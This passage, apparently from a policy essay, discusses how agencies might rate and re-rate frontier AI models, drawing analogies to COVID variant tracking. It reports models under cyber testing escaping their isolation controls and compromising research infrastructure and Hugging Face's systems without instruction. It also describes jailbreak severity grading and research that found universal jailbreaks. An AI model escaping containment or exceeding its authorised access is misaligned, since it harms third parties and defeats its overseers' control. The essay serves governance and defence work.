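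GovAI's reviewers were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They valued the risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that the company hadn't weakened any existing safeguards. They worried that Anthropic had lost people's trust, since many had understood its old promise to pause as binding, and that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They left open whether the change would do good overall, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react.

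Critics were still objecting in July, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse part of the rewrite.

Anthropic's old policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep under assessment. Anthropic removed them from the new policy, where GovAI found no explanation for the change. Given the cyber abilities of Anthropic's newer models, this is probably the decision that looks worst in hindsight.

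Anthropic has kept changing its rules. GovAI describes the research threshold in version 3.0 as based only on the pace of progress, while the current policy also counts models that could replace the company's research staff. OpenAI started revising its framework again in August. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it makes a record of ratings over several years almost impossible to interpret.

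Whenever a public scheme changes its rules, it could rate the same set of about five well-known models under both the old and the new rules. If all five drop a tier, readers will know that the scale has changed. The extra ratings would take a few days' work if the agency had kept the original test results.

### What should reopen a rating

An agency should reconsider a rating when something happens that could make it wrong, without waiting for the next scheduled review. It helps to rate the underlying model and the model in use separately, because the same event can affect the two ratings differently.

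| Event | Underlying model | Model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adds a tool | Goes up if the tool brings out an ability that testers missed | Needs a new rating before customers get the tool |
| Someone fine-tunes the model | The new version needs its own rating | The new version needs its own rating |
| Someone finds a way around the safeguards | Stays the same | Goes up until the developer fixes the problem |
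| The model is involved in an incident | Goes up if the incident reveals a new ability | Goes up if a safeguard failed |
| Society's defences improve | Stays the same | Can go down once the defences are working |

A developer can announce new tools and fine-tuning in advance, but incidents come without warning. This year, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got around their isolation controls. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence about the underlying models and OpenAI's test environment, but weaker evidence about customer products, which have more safeguards. An agency should therefore raise the underlying rating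 for loss of control first, then check whether the products could do the same.

An incident with one model is also a reason to test similar models from other companies, which may have the same weakness.

### Grading jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyber tasks led the US government this year to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. Officials and developers had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was.

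In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale like the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Anthropic had already published a detailed example, a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, when it restored access to Fable 5.

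Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak gets a 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, Anthropic can raise the level set by the total, for example if a fix will take a long time, but can't lower it. This is a good rule, because a developer under pressure will find it easier to think of reasons for a lower level than for a higher one.

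One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that leads a model to this flaw today gets a 0, because every security scanner already detects it. The jailbreak would have received a higher grade if the model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could.

These grades measure marginal risk, so they can stay low even while attacks become more common. They help a developer decide how quickly to fix a jailbreak, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

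An agency could tie its own tiers to the jailbreak grade with a simple rule. If a jailbreak reaches level 3 or 4, the deployed model gets the same rating for that danger as the underlying model, because its safeguards no longer make much difference. The rating comes back down once someone outside the company confirms that the fix works. A level 1 or 2 jailbreak leads to a repair but no alert. Under this rule, a narrow jailbreak would be unlikely to shut down a whole product unless it produced something exceptionally harmful.

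Ratings shouldn't treat safeguards as perfect until someone reports a flaw. AI Frontiers describes research that found between tens and hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in two of four frontier models. The researchers only had to combine simple, public techniques. A product with safeguards like those two models' should start with a rating close to the underlying model's.

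### When defences improve

OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help people repair their software faster than attackers can exploit it. If the defenders succeed, some models will become less dangerous without changing, much as immunity made SARS-CoV-2 less dangerous.

In the earlier ransomware example, the new model raised the criminals' success rate to 8% and yearly losses to $32 million. If businesses repaired enough of their systems to bring the success rate back to 5%, losses would fall to $20 million. That is below the regulator's limit of $25 million, so a tier based on expected harm could come down.

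In a scheme based on capability thresholds, the model would still be above the threshold. Officials would have to move the threshold, which is a change to the rules, and then check every other model against it. They should do this on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, so that no developer can ask for a new threshold just before a launch.

Either way, the defences have to be in place. A patch that most small clinics haven't installed doesn't protect them, however long it has been available. The agency should also name the defence in its decision, so that the rating goes back up if the defence stops working.

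### When a rating should come down

ECDC removes a variant from its active list if the variant has stopped circulating, if it has circulated for a long time without affecting the overall situation, or if scientific evidence shows that it has no worrying properties. ECDC's *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern as of 28 August 2026* (2026) gives a specific reason for each removal and links to a log of past decisions. ECDC removed Alpha because it had nearly disappeared after Delta arrived, but the document still records that Alpha spread more easily and caused more severe disease than earlier variants.

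The first reason applies to a closed model that its developer has withdrawn. The public list could mark the model "withdrawn" and keep its last tier, much as WHO does with its "previously circulating" variants. If the developer released the model again, it would keep that tier.

The second reason applies only to harms that would happen often. If a model would cause about one serious cyberattack a month, a quiet year is strong evidence that something has changed. But a quiet year or two is almost no evidence of change for a model like Model A, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe.

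The most straightforward reason to change a rating is better evidence. Model E moved down a tier on day 55 because a second test, which it was less likely to recognise, also showed little danger.

A harder question is whether a model's tier should drop just because newer models are more dangerous. Developers haven't settled which baseline to measure risk against, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice an open question. The argument for dropping the tier is that attackers will choose the stronger model, so restrictions on the older one mostly inconvenience honest users.

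The release of a newer model is a reason to relax the restrictions on an older one, but not to lower its tier. The Delta variant of COVID-19 replaced Alpha because the two variants competed for the same people to infect. A new AI model doesn't remove the old one from anybody's computer. If a gang could use a model to shut down a hospital in 2026, it can probably still do so in 2028 unless the hospital has improved its defences. A hospital that saw the model fall from tier 4 to tier 2 would reasonably think it could relax.

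If old models keep their tiers, the top tier will gradually fill up, as WHO's did with Omicron. The agency should then add a tier above it rather than narrow it, so that old ratings stay valid and the worst new models still stand out.

### Raising the tier of an open-weight model

Raising a model's rating is much less useful once its weights are public, because the developer can add filters or restrict access only for the copies it runs itself. Hosting sites can remove the files, which will stop some casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep it and pass it on.

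The developer of an open-weight model can release a version that resists a new jailbreak, but attackers will keep the old one. An agency can never be sure that the model has stopped circulating, so it can't lower the rating on that basis.

The higher rating can still help the people who might be attacked. They may need a head start, because criminals can also use a public alert to learn which model to download. If the danger is a cyberattack, the agency could privately warn software companies and critical services a few days before it publishes the new tier, much as security researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before they announce it. The new rating should also apply to the developer's next release from the same family until tests show otherwise, because the developer can still withhold that model's weights.
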